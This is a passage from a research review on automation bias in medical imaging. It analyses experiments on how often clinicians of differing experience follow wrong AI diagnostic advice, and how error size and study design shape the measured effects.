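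This happened even though Küper and colleagues picked the images for wrong advice at random. Five images are probably too few for random selection to even out their difficulty. The problem is likely to be worse when the wrong advice comes from a model's real errors, as it did in Brescia.

Liu's reanalysis of a trip-planning experiment shows how a baseline can change a study's apparent result. In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) gave 258 people planning tasks and an AI that was sometimes wrong. The tasks had three levels of complexity and either more or less predictable outcomes. They reported that people relied more on the AI, and less appropriately, when tasks were complex and uncertain.

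Liu measured final accuracy on the cases with wrong advice. It ranged from 21% to 72% across the six combinations of complexity and uncertainty, and varied strongly with complexity (χ² = 14.02, p < 0.001). People did badly on some of the tasks mainly because they found them hard, and they had done about as badly before they saw the advice. On average, accuracy fell only from 47.3% to 45.7%. After Liu adjusted for accuracy on the same cases before the advice, the effect of complexity was no longer significant (χ² = 4.26, p = 0.119). Final accuracy alone could therefore wrongly suggest that complexity made people more vulnerable to wrong advice.

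The reanalysis doesn't rule out a modest effect of complexity (p = 0.119). Salimzadeh and colleagues also measured reliance, whereas Liu measured accuracy, and people could rely more on an AI in complex tasks without losing much accuracy if they had few right answers to lose. The reanalysis does show that CP− alone can't distinguish a person who was misled from one who never knew the answer. Suppose two residents each get wrong advice on 100 cases. One is right on 50 before the advice and keeps all 50 right answers, while the other is right on 80 and keeps 50. Both have a CP− of 50%, but the advice harmed only the second.

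### Answering first may change behaviour

The two-step design may make people more attached to their first answer by having them write it down. People generally give too much weight to their own estimate and too little to an adviser's. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes several explanations for this, including anchoring, in which people stay too close to their initial estimate. If recording a first answer strengthens this tendency, two-step studies will report a higher RSR and a lower RAIR than the same clinicians would show if they saw the advice from the start.

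Some evidence suggests that people resist wrong advice better when they make their own judgment before seeing it. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups, which judged classroom scenarios before seeing the AI's recommendation, after seeing it, or without AI. When the recommendation was misleading, those who answered first were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% of the time for those who saw the recommendation first. They also copied the misleading recommendation in full less often (25.8% compared with 46.8%). The participants were trainee teachers rather than clinicians, but the 16-point gap in accuracy is larger than the effect of wrong advice on the dermatologists.

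The difference was smaller among professional radiologists. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eight of them answered before seeing the AI's output, and after seeing it they changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements. Those changes were about 5% of the cases where they and the AI had disagreed. When the AI flagged a finding, these eight reported it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the 11 radiologists who saw the flags from the start. On the findings where experts most often agree, those who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%), but with so few participants that difference could easily be due to chance.

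A two-step test may therefore make clinicians look more resilient than they would be at work if the tool normally shows its advice beside the image, as BS-Net did in one of the Brescia conditions. Using a separate unaided group, such as the one in Yan's experiment, avoids this. Researchers can also rotate the cases between conditions. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) made two versions of their experiment, so that every pair of faces appeared with immediate advice for some participants and with advice on request for others. Rotating cases between aided and unaided conditions in the same way would give B− from one set of clinicians and CP− from another on identical cases, without asking anyone to answer before seeing the advice. It would not give RAIR or RSR, because both require the same clinician's answer to the same case before the advice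 appeared.

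## Are large AI errors easier to reject than small ones?

When BS-Net was off by more than about 3 points, the Brescia residents' errors stopped rising with its errors. Savardi and colleagues took this as a sign of critical thinking. Psychologists who study advice use a very simple model of how people combine their own estimate with someone else's, which helps in judging this interpretation.

### The averaging model

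Suppose a clinician forms an estimate, sees the AI's, and settles somewhere between the two:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

Here w is the weight of advice, from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for copying it. Subtracting the true value from each estimate gives the same equation for errors:

final error = (1 − w) × own error + w × AI's error

If w, the weight a clinician gives the AI's advice, is constant and the clinician's own error is unrelated to the AI's, each extra point of AI error adds w points to the final error. A graph of final error against AI error is then a straight line with slope w. If the line flattens as AI error grows, and the clinician's own error is still unrelated to the AI's, then w falls as the advice becomes less plausible.

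In this example, an X-ray has a true score of 6, and a resident would score it at 7 without help. The table compares a resident who always gives the AI's score a weight of 0.6 with one who steadily lowers that weight to 0.2 as the AI's score gets more extreme.

| AI's score | AI's error | Final score, w fixed at 0.6 | Falling w | Final score, falling w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 8.2 | 0.60 | 8.2 |
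| 10 | 4 | 8.8 | 0.47 | 8.4 |
| 11 | 5 | 9.4 | 0.33 | 8.3 |
| 12 | 6 | 10.0 | 0.20 | 8.0 |

If the resident gives the AI's score a fixed weight, doubling the AI's error from 3 to 6 points raises the resident's error from 2.2 to 4.0. If that weight falls as the AI's error grows, the resident ends up slightly closer to the truth after the larger mistake than after the smaller one, and the resident's error is largest when the AI's score is 10.

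However, people can give a large error less weight than a small one and still be misled more by it, because advice shifts their estimate by its weight multiplied by its distance from that estimate. An AI score of 12 is 5 points from the resident's own score of 7, and a score of 9 is only 2 points away, so w must fall below 0.24 before the larger error does less harm. If w fell only to 0.4, the resident would finish at 9.0, further off than with the smaller error.

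In the model, clinicians can see how far the AI's score is from their own, but not how far it is from the truth. A resident whose own score is badly wrong will therefore find correct advice implausible. Discounting advice that is far from their own score protects accurate clinicians from large AI errors, but it also leads inaccurate clinicians to discount advice that would have corrected them.

### What the Brescia slopes would require

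When BS-Net's error was between 2 and 3 points, the residents' errors rose roughly point for point with it. If the errors they would have made without BS-Net were unrelated to its errors, that slope would mean they gave its score a weight of about 1, which amounts to copying the total. The average weight in the studies of clinicians described below is about half that.

Harder images are a more likely cause. If each extra point of BS-Net error came with an extra point of error in the residents' own estimates, the slope would be 1 no matter how much weight they gave the AI.

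The flat part above 3 points could mean that residents gave the AI less weight as its errors grew, but one or two unusual images could also explain it, because few images had errors that large. The scale's maximum of 18 may also matter, because BS-Net can be 10 points too high only on an X-ray with a true score of 8 or less. The largest overestimates therefore occur in lungs with mild or moderate damage. If residents find the mildest cases easy to score, their errors there would be small even if they gave the AI its usual weight.

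Experiments that record a first estimate can measure the weight directly, and psychologists have run many of them.

### How people treat distant advice

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked students to date historical events such as the opening of the Suez Canal, showed them an answer they believed came from another student, and let them revise their own. In one experiment with 76 students, a computer generated the advice by adding or subtracting about 18, 43 or 72 years from each student's first answer. Half of this advice shifted away from the correct date, which makes it a reasonable substitute for wrong AI advice.

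The students who knew more history gave this misleading advice a weight of 0.29 when it was near, 0.23 at the middle distance and 0.18 when it was far. But multiplying each weight by its distance suggests that they still moved about 5, 10 and 13 years in the wrong direction, so the shift kept growing with distance, though more slowly. The students who knew less gave weights of 0.34, 0.28 and 0.34, which means shifts of roughly 6, 12 and 25 years, so the farthest advice moved them about twice as far as the middle-distance advice.

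Yaniv used only three distances, too few to show the shape of the curve. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, tested more distances in six experiments on 344 students, who estimated flight distances, calories or historical dates. The advice differed from the student's own estimate by 5% to 75%, and in later experiments by up to about 150%.

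Students gave little weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate. The weight peaked when the advice was about 64% away, then gradually declined. The low weight on near advice contradicts Yaniv, who found that knowledgeable students weighted near advice most. Schultze and colleagues attribute this to Yaniv's broad categories, and they found the same curve when they switched to historical dates, which Yaniv had used. The decline for distant advice agrees with Yaniv but was weak. It was statistically significant in three of the six experiments and not in the pooled data.

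In all six experiments across the two studies, the further the advice was from students' own answer, the further they moved towards it. Schultze and colleagues tested a prediction from social judgment theory, an account of attitude change, that a very extreme message moves people less than a moderate one. They found no sign of this at any distance they tried.

When the advice was close to their own estimate, students often kept the estimate but became more confident in it. The weight doesn't capture this gain in confidence. A resident who has scored an X-ray 3 points too high and sees an AI score 4 points too high may keep the original score and stop checking.

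Radiologists may find it easier to reject a bad suggestion than students guessing calories do, because an X-ray may plainly contradict the AI, whereas a calorie question offers nothing to check the suggestion against. Harries, Yaniv and Harvey found in *Combining advice* that people discount an extreme opinion when it appears in a small group of opinions, but clinicians usually have just one AI to consult and can compare its advice only with their own estimate.

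### Clinicians and distant advice

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* tested whether general practitioners (GPs) respond differently to advice depending on how far it is from their own estimate. The researchers gave 157 GPs descriptions of 20 patients with possible bowel cancer. The GPs estimated each patient's risk, saw the figure from QCancer, a validated risk calculator, and could then revise their estimate.

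These GPs gave the calculator an average weight of 0.54, although experienced GPs in an earlier study had claimed to ignore such a calculator when it conflicted with their judgement. The weight fell only slightly as the gap between the calculator's figure and their own grew. When the gap was small, each extra point moved their estimates by another 0.78 points. When it was 50 points, each extra point still moved them by about 0.58 on the fitted curve. The calculator's figures were genuine, not deliberately wrong, so the results show how GPs respond to surprising advice rather than to bad advice as such.

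The average also hides how individual GPs responded. They kept their own figure in 29% of responses, adopted the calculator's outright in 27%, and landed near the midpoint in only 12%. If clinicians treat large errors the same way, most might reject a very wrong score while a few accept it completely, and a flat average line would not show those few.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Stuck on Suggestions*, using an AI that was often wrong. They asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then again two weeks later with the AI's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a working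 model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common method of sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (about 7%), an expert abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29, an expert corrected a wrong answer after seeing a correct AI estimate. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, although it reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

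The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

Rosbach and colleagues also fitted the averaging model to their data.

| | Overall | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
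| Weight on the expert's own first estimate | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Correct judgements overturned | 38 of 560 | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 23.6 | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI. It didn't increase the number of correct judgements they overturned, but the resulting errors were larger. With 19 cases in each condition, the difference in error size could easily be due to chance. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, and experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more.

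The appendix contains the result closest to this section's question. Experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was nearer the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. They appear to have been very good at telling good advice from bad, though they still gave bad advice almost a third of the weight.

Some of that gap is probably a statistical artefact, because no group estimated the images twice without AI. An expert whose first estimate was unusually poor would tend to do better two weeks later even without AI, and would seem to move towards the AI whenever it was nearer the truth. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) found a similar artefact in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. Weaker radiologists appeared to benefit more from AI when the same cases were used to measure both unaided skill and benefit,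 but there was no clear link between the two when each was measured on separate cases. The same problem affects the 38 overturned judgements, since an expert whose estimates are close to 25% will sometimes cross that threshold without any advice.

Yu and colleagues also have the most direct evidence on error size. They analysed an experiment in which 140 radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings on chest X-rays. The radiologists read some cases with the AI's probabilities and some without, so the experiment had the unaided baseline that Brescia lacked.

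| AI's error (points out of 100) | Change in radiologists' average error with AI |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | 0.7 smaller |
| 20 to 40 | 1.5 larger |
| 40 to 60 | 3.6 larger |
| 60 to 80 | 6.6 larger |
| Over 80 | 16.8 larger |

The worse the AI's error, the more harm it did, and the largest increase was between the last two groups. The last group has only 371 readings, but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval (9.4 points) is above the average for the group before it.

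The pattern held for eight of the 15 findings and ran the other way for two, consolidation and bacterial pneumonia. The direction of the error also mattered. The AI made radiologists less accurate when it set a probability more than 20 points too high, but they improved on average when it was up to 60 points too low. Under the averaging model, this could be because errors in opposite directions cancel. If radiologists working alone tend to set probabilities too high, an AI figure that is too low will pull their estimates back towards the truth. Yu and colleagues did not test this, and they warn against inferring a mental mechanism from their results, because the AI's errors were not assigned at random and may be correlated with other features of a case.

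### Do plausible errors do more damage?

The Brescia result raises the concern that moderate errors are more dangerous than gross ones, because clinicians may reject gross errors but accept moderate ones, which look like something a competent colleague might have said. If so, a developer who removed only the gross errors would be removing the ones that clinicians catch anyway.

The claim that one moderate error does more damage than one gross error is poorly supported. The worked example shows that it is arithmetically possible, but only if the weight given to advice falls faster than the distance grows, and neither the student experiments nor the GP study found that. Yu and colleagues found that larger errors did more harm. The main evidence for the claim is the flat line from Brescia, which has several other explanations.

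A weaker claim, that moderate errors do more total harm because they are more common, is more convincing. In Yu and colleagues' data, an error of over 80 points reduced accuracy about 11 times as much as an error of 20 to 40 points, so the milder errors would do more total harm if they were more than 11 times as common. That is quite likely for a reasonably good model. In this experiment, the AI was off by more than 80 points in only 371 readings and by less than 20 points in 176,130.

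The Brescia and chest X-ray results may also differ because a numerically large error can still look plausible. A resident who sees a severity score of 14 beside nearly clear lungs can tell that the score is wrong. A radiologist who sees a 90% probability of a rib fracture may look again at a faint line and decide that it is a fracture, even if there is none. Whether clinicians reject wrong advice may therefore depend more on how visibly the image contradicts it than on the size of the error. None of these diagnostic studies tested this by showing different clinicians the same image with errors of different sizes.

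### What counts as a large error without a scale?

Many diagnoses are not numerical. If an AI diagnoses pneumonia when the patient has a blood clot in the lung, the error has no numerical size, so "large" needs a different definition.

An error could also be called large if it changes what the clinician does. Rosbach and colleagues used this definition when they judged estimates against the 25% line. If an AI reports 27% tumour cells instead of 23%, it is only 4 points out, but the laboratory may then test an inadequate sample and get a falsely negative result. Reporting 80% instead of 40% is a 40-point error, but it leaves the sample on the same side of the line. Cancer referral also depends on a threshold. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, another report on the GP study, gives it as a 3% risk, set by NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines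 in England. An estimate of 4% instead of 2% crosses that threshold, while 50% instead of 30% does not. Clinicians may not notice when an error is large in this sense. Only four of the 94 GPs who left comments at the end of the study mentioned the threshold.

"Large" could also refer to the harm an error would cause if the clinician accepted it, or to how badly the diagnosis fits the evidence. Fit is the nearest equivalent to distance on a numerical scale, and researchers could measure it by asking clinicians to diagnose the same case without AI. A wrong answer would count as plausible if a third of them also gave it, and as a gross error if none of them would consider it.

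A dangerous AI error can still be plausible. If a patient has chest pain from a clot in the lung and the AI suggests a strained muscle, the suggestion fits much of the evidence, but following it could kill the patient. Research on advice gives some reason to think that clinicians discount suggestions that are far from their own view, but no reason to think that they discount suggestions for being dangerous.

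## How often do clinicians follow wrong AI advice in imaging, and does experience protect them?

Clinicians who read medical images often follow wrong AI advice, and beginners usually follow it more than specialists do. The rates vary widely between experiments, partly because of the clinicians' skill and partly because of how the researchers produced the wrong advice and what they compared it with. In one mammography study, beginners were right on a fifth of the cases where the advice was wrong. In a more recent study, advanced residents did almost as well with wrong advice as with right advice.

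### Experiments from 2021 to 2023

Clinicians were following wrong computer advice before today's AI existed. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier research in which wrong prompts from mammography software made readers miss cancers that they had read correctly without it. Between 2021 and 2023, three research groups tested how doctors respond to diagnoses that seemed to come from a modern AI, but none of the groups used a real one.

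Gaube and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a diagnosis, and two of the eight diagnoses were wrong. The wrong two varied at random between participants, so the wrong advice was not tied to harder cases. Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong diagnoses and 28% accepted both. Among the other doctors, 17% rejected both and 42% accepted both. Radiologists rejected about half of the wrong diagnoses overall, and the other doctors rejected about 38%. Each diagnosis was labelled as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist, and the label made no significant difference.

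Those rejection rates are a lenient measure of how well doctors resisted wrong advice, because Gaube and colleagues counted any disagreement with a wrong diagnosis as correct, even if the doctor's alternative was also wrong. They also call doctors who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible", but two cases are too few to show that these doctors are a distinct type. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of rejecting each wrong diagnosis, a quarter would reject both and a quarter would accept both, which is close to the study's result.

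Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, used the two-step design. Fifty general practitioners (GPs) diagnosed ten skin lesions from a photograph and a short history, then saw a fictitious AI's diagnosis and could revise their answer. On the two lesions with wrong advice, correct diagnoses fell from 46% to 22% and correct management plans from 54% to 25%. For one of the two, a cancer that the AI misdiagnosed as benign, the share of GPs choosing the right plan fell from 76% to 46%.

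Micocci and colleagues report that only 10% of the GPs correctly disagreed with the AI's wrong diagnoses. These are the GPs they classed as resilient, using an index of each GP's answers across both lesions. The figure slightly understates the GPs' performance, since 22% of their diagnoses were still correct after wrong advice. Even so, the GPs kept at most about half of their initially correct answers.

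*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported the largest fall in accuracy. In the study, 27 radiologists assigned a BI-RADS category to each of 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table combines the results with figures on the radiologists' experience from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

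| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody read these mammograms without advice, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge. The inexperienced readers' fall from 79.7% to 19.8% correct therefore combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. If they would have been right half the time without advice, each effect would be about 30 percentage points. The two percentages also come from different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder.

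Right advice seems to have helped readers substantially. All three groups scored about 80% with it, although readers with five months' experience would be unlikely to match readers with more than ten years' experience if both worked alone. Right advice probably helped the beginners most, so the fall in scores from right to wrong advice overstates the harm of wrong advice more for them (60 points) than for the very experienced (37 points). Some of the gap between the two groups' scores with wrong advice, 19.8% and 45.5%, may also reflect a difference in unaided skill.

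The harm is still evident without a baseline, because a score of 19.8% is about what a reader would get by picking one of five categories at random, and radiologists with even a few months' training should do better.

The beginners' reliance made sense given that they gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2. They were also much more likely than the very experienced readers to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, an error that can lead to unnecessary tests for healthy women.

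### The same cases with right and wrong advice

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues designed the 2026 Ankara study so that case difficulty could not explain the results. They prepared two versions of 15 written descriptions of breast images, one with a risk estimate that matched expert opinion and one with an estimate that did not. Twenty residents each saw one version of every case, and for each case half of them saw the wrong estimate. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

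| | Right management, right estimate | Right management, wrong estimate | Right category, right estimate | Right category, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early residents | 77.3% | 45.3% | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% | 88.0% | 85.3% |

Wrong AI estimates barely hurt the advanced residents' performance. Early residents did worst on the cancers, where mistakes mattered most. They chose the right management for cancers in 23 of 25 readings when the AI's estimate was right, but in 12 of 25 when it was falsely low. Advanced residents did so in 22 of 25 readings with a right estimate and 24 of 25 with a falsely low one.

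This study also has no unaided arm, so the early residents' 32-point fall includes any help they got from right estimates as well as any harm from wrong ones. The comparison is still fairer than the one in Dratsch's experiment because the cases were identical.

The wrong estimates were also far off, differing from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points (median 41). Residents in Brescia seemed to resist BS-Net's largest errors, but the early residents in Ankara followed many errors that an experienced colleague found implausible. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the right ones, so they had some doubts, but often not enough to reject the advice. A large error may be easy to reject only for someone who already has a good idea of the answer.

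When residents classified a lesion correctly despite a wrong AI risk estimate, they still chose the management that the estimate implied in 19.4% of cases. A resident might recognise a lesion as benign but order a biopsy because the AI gave a high risk. The reverse pattern, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations, so Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that advice affects management decisions more than classifications.

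Their totals contradict that second figure. With wrong estimates, residents chose the right management in 101 of 150 readings but the right category in only 93, so choosing the wrong category and the right management must have been more common than the reverse. The 19.4% does show that residents can read an image correctly and still make the wrong decision. It is weak evidence that AI influences decisions more than readings, and some of those residents might have chosen the same management without any advice.

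### False alarms

An image-reading tool can cause an error of commission by marking something harmless. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, using real mistakes made by a commercial AI. Nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Each reader saw every scan once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart, and used the AI for half of the scans in each session. The readings without AI provided a baseline, which the mammography experiment lacked.

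On ten of the scans, the AI had marked a normal structure, such as a loop in a blood vessel. The table shows how the readers judged those spots, with 30 readings per group in each condition.

| Readers (three per group) | Sure there was no aneurysm: without AI | Sure there was no aneurysm: with false mark | Follow-up MRI advised: without AI | Follow-up MRI advised: with false mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
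| Residents with up to a year of neuroradiology | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

The residents were as confident as the specialists when they worked alone, but false marks reduced their confidence far more, and only the residents' changes were statistically significant. Each group had only three readers, so one suggestible resident could account for much of the effect. Kim and colleagues told readers to look at the AI's marks before the original images, which may have made the marks more influential.

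The residents also gained the most from the AI, finding 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) describes this as a pattern in which gain and risk are concentrated in the same group.

Whether finding more aneurysms justifies the extra MRI scans depends on how common aneurysms are. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2% of patients have one, only about one in nine of a typical tool's marks would be correct. In 1,000 patients, such a tool would correctly mark about 18 of the 20 with an aneurysm and falsely mark about 162 others. If residents responded as they did in the experiment, they would find about six more aneurysms and recommend about 65 more unnecessary MRI scans.

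A reader may recommend follow-up without believing the AI. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Better diagnostic skill would not prevent that kind of commission error.

### Cancers that the AI missed

Experience seems to give less protection against errors of omission. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, judged them again with a commercial AI that marked suspicious regions. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these (about ten) when working alone and 39% (five to six) when using the AI.

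On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, so they wrongly recalled fewer women. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, interprets this as well-judged scepticism towards the AI's marks. Kim and colleagues found that false marks had the opposite effect on residents.

Another explanation is that many of the false marks were reassuring. The software marked any region whose suspicion score reached 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly chose recall when working alone, but only two did with the AI. A reader already worried about a region could reasonably take a score of 35 to mean that it was probably harmless.

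The results could also come from the readers becoming less willing to recall women in general. Anyone who recalls fewer women will miss more cancers and clear more healthy women, and these readers did both. All ten read without AI first, so something other than the AI could have made them less willing to recall women by the second session. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used the same order with 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer. Its readers' overall sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% with AI, and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%.

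The AI could have led readers to require stronger evidence before recalling a woman, as Alberdi and colleagues suggested for mammography prompts. Either way, a fall from ten cancers to five or six seems too large for ordinary variation between sessions. Comparing this fall with any change on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would help show how much of it came from the missing marks.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI, against 0.47 without it. This drop is small compared with the loss of almost half the cancers they had found without the AI, so reduced searching is probably only part of the explanation. Where the readers looked may matter more. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports a Dutch study in which radiologists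 with AI support spent more time on the marked areas and less on the rest of the breast. This helps when the mark is right, but it could mean that an unmarked cancer gets less attention.

A specialist can examine a false mark and dismiss it, but has no mark to examine when the software misses a cancer. Specialists may also have less reason to expect misses. Many readers in the aneurysm study assumed that the manufacturer had designed the software to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about what it might miss. Kim and colleagues did not test missed aneurysms, so the comparison between false alarms and omissions comes from different studies, with different images and software.

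### High error rates and simulated AI

The AI was wrong far more often in these experiments than a useful product would be. Its advice was wrong on 20% of the lesions the GPs saw, 25% of Gaube's X-rays and 30% of Dratsch's test mammograms. In the aneurysm, eye-tracking and Ankara studies, it was wrong about half the time. Sánchez concludes that Dratsch's experiment and the eye-tracking study show that radiologists are susceptible to AI errors, but do not show how large the effect would be in practice.

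As in the experiment with fake hotel reviews, testing people with an AI that is often wrong exaggerates the total damage from wrong advice. Dratsch's inexperienced readers were right on about 62% of the 40 test mammograms. If the AI had been wrong on only 5% of cases, and they had responded to right and wrong advice as they did in the test, they would have scored about 77%.

Its effect on how people treat each piece of wrong advice is harder to predict. Participants who see many mistakes may become suspicious and follow a smaller share of them than they would with a tool that rarely fails. But following bad advice in an experiment harms no patient, so participants may also be less careful than radiologists at work. The simulated errors may also differ from real ones. A researcher can attach a wrong category to an image that most radiologists would find easy, while a real model's mistakes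 may fall on harder images that more people would misread even without the advice.

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tested an AI with a more realistic error rate in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. Thirteen clinicians diagnosed ear disease from 100 images, first alone and then, three months later, with a working AI that was right on 95 of them. With the AI, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 89.7% among professors, from 65.0% to 93.8% among senior residents and from 54.4% to 86.6% among junior residents. Because all the clinicians worked alone first, practice may account for some of the gain.

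Between the two sessions, held three months apart, 384 wrong diagnoses became right and 46 right ones became wrong. In 33 of those 46, the AI's advice matched the clinician's original, correct diagnosis, so following the AI cannot explain the change. That leaves 13 cases out of 1,300 in which wrong advice may have replaced a right answer.

This total is low mostly because the AI was rarely wrong. When it was wrong, the clinicians were still fairly likely to follow it. The published counts imply that they kept about 70% of the right answers that the AI contradicted (their RSR) and adopted right advice in about 85% of the cases where they had first been wrong (their RAIR). The 70% estimate is based on just five images.

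Other recent studies also found smaller effects than Dratsch and colleagues did. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) compared participants' readings of X-rays before and after AI feedback. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found that ten residents changed their category in 9.7% of readings after seeing the AI's output. The residents changed their confidence about twice as often, usually upwards. When only their confidence changed, it was usually because they trusted the AI, not because they had looked at the image again, and accuracy figures would not show this unearned confidence.

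Radiologists can also recognise a real AI's mistakes. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76. This figure leaves out the cases in which most of them agreed with the AI when it was wrong, so it doesn't show how often they caught its mistakes.

### Years of experience and skill at the task

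Experience almost completely protected the advanced residents in Ankara and the neuroradiologists who saw false aneurysm marks. It only reduced the effect of wrong advice among Dratsch's readers and in the comparison between radiologists and other doctors. The AI's omissions badly affected the British screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Taib and colleagues tested no beginners, who might have done even worse.

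Years in practice are probably a poor measure of what protects clinicians from following wrong AI advice. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists with more years in practice diagnosed more accurately overall, but neither years in practice nor anything else they measured significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. However, each doctor received wrong advice on only two cases, so the study could easily have missed a real link.

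Skill at the specific task seems to matter more. In the GP study, those who resisted wrong advice were more likely to regularly use a dermatoscope (a magnifier for examining skin) and felt more confident in dermatology. Age and training made little difference. The evidence is thin, because only five GPs counted as resilient to wrong advice on diagnosis and seven on management, and three quarters of the whole sample had less than five years' experience.

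A comparison with the German dermatologists whom Küper and colleagues tested is consistent with this. In both studies, participants assessed images of skin lesions, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. In the cases with wrong advice, 46% of the GPs' first answers and 51% of the dermatologists' were right. After the advice, accuracy fell by 24 percentage points among the GPs and by 7 among the dermatologists. The tasks differed, since the GPs chose between several diagnoses and the dermatologists rated lesions from benign to malignant, but the gap between the two drops is large.

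The Ankara study cannot show whether years of training or the breast rotation mattered, because every advanced resident had more years and had completed the rotation. Separating the two would require comparing residents in the same year who had and had not done the rotation. The aneurysm study likewise cannot separate general radiology experience from neuroradiology experience, because its middle group had more of both than the residents and less of both than the specialists. That group had five or more years in radiology and two to three in neuroradiology. False marks affected them less than they affected the residents, but apparently more than they affected the specialists.

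Experienced clinicians may also reject wrong advice simply because they tend to reject advice, right or wrong. Judging from the counts in the ear study, the professors kept 11 of the 12 or 13 correct answers that the AI contradicted, while the residents kept only about six in ten of theirs. But the professors also rejected the AI's advice more often overall, in 34% of disagreements compared with 16% for senior residents, and their final diagnosis was wrong in 15 of their 26 rejections. With the AI's help, the senior residents were more accurate than the professors. The dermatologists adopted correct advice in only 10% of the cases where it would have helped, whereas the GPs corrected at least half of their wrong diagnoses on everyday lesions after correct advice.

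Rejecting AI advice is not a sign of skill in a beginner. When junior residents in the ear study overruled the AI, they were right only 8 times out of 48. Telling them to be more sceptical would probably have made them less accurate, because they could not yet tell which advice to doubt. The advanced residents in Ankara could tell, with high confidence in the right estimates and very little in the wrong ones, and they made good decisions with both. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathology experts relied less on AI, but lower reliance alone doesn't show that they could tell good advice from bad.

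## Do clinicians resist wrong advice from language models?

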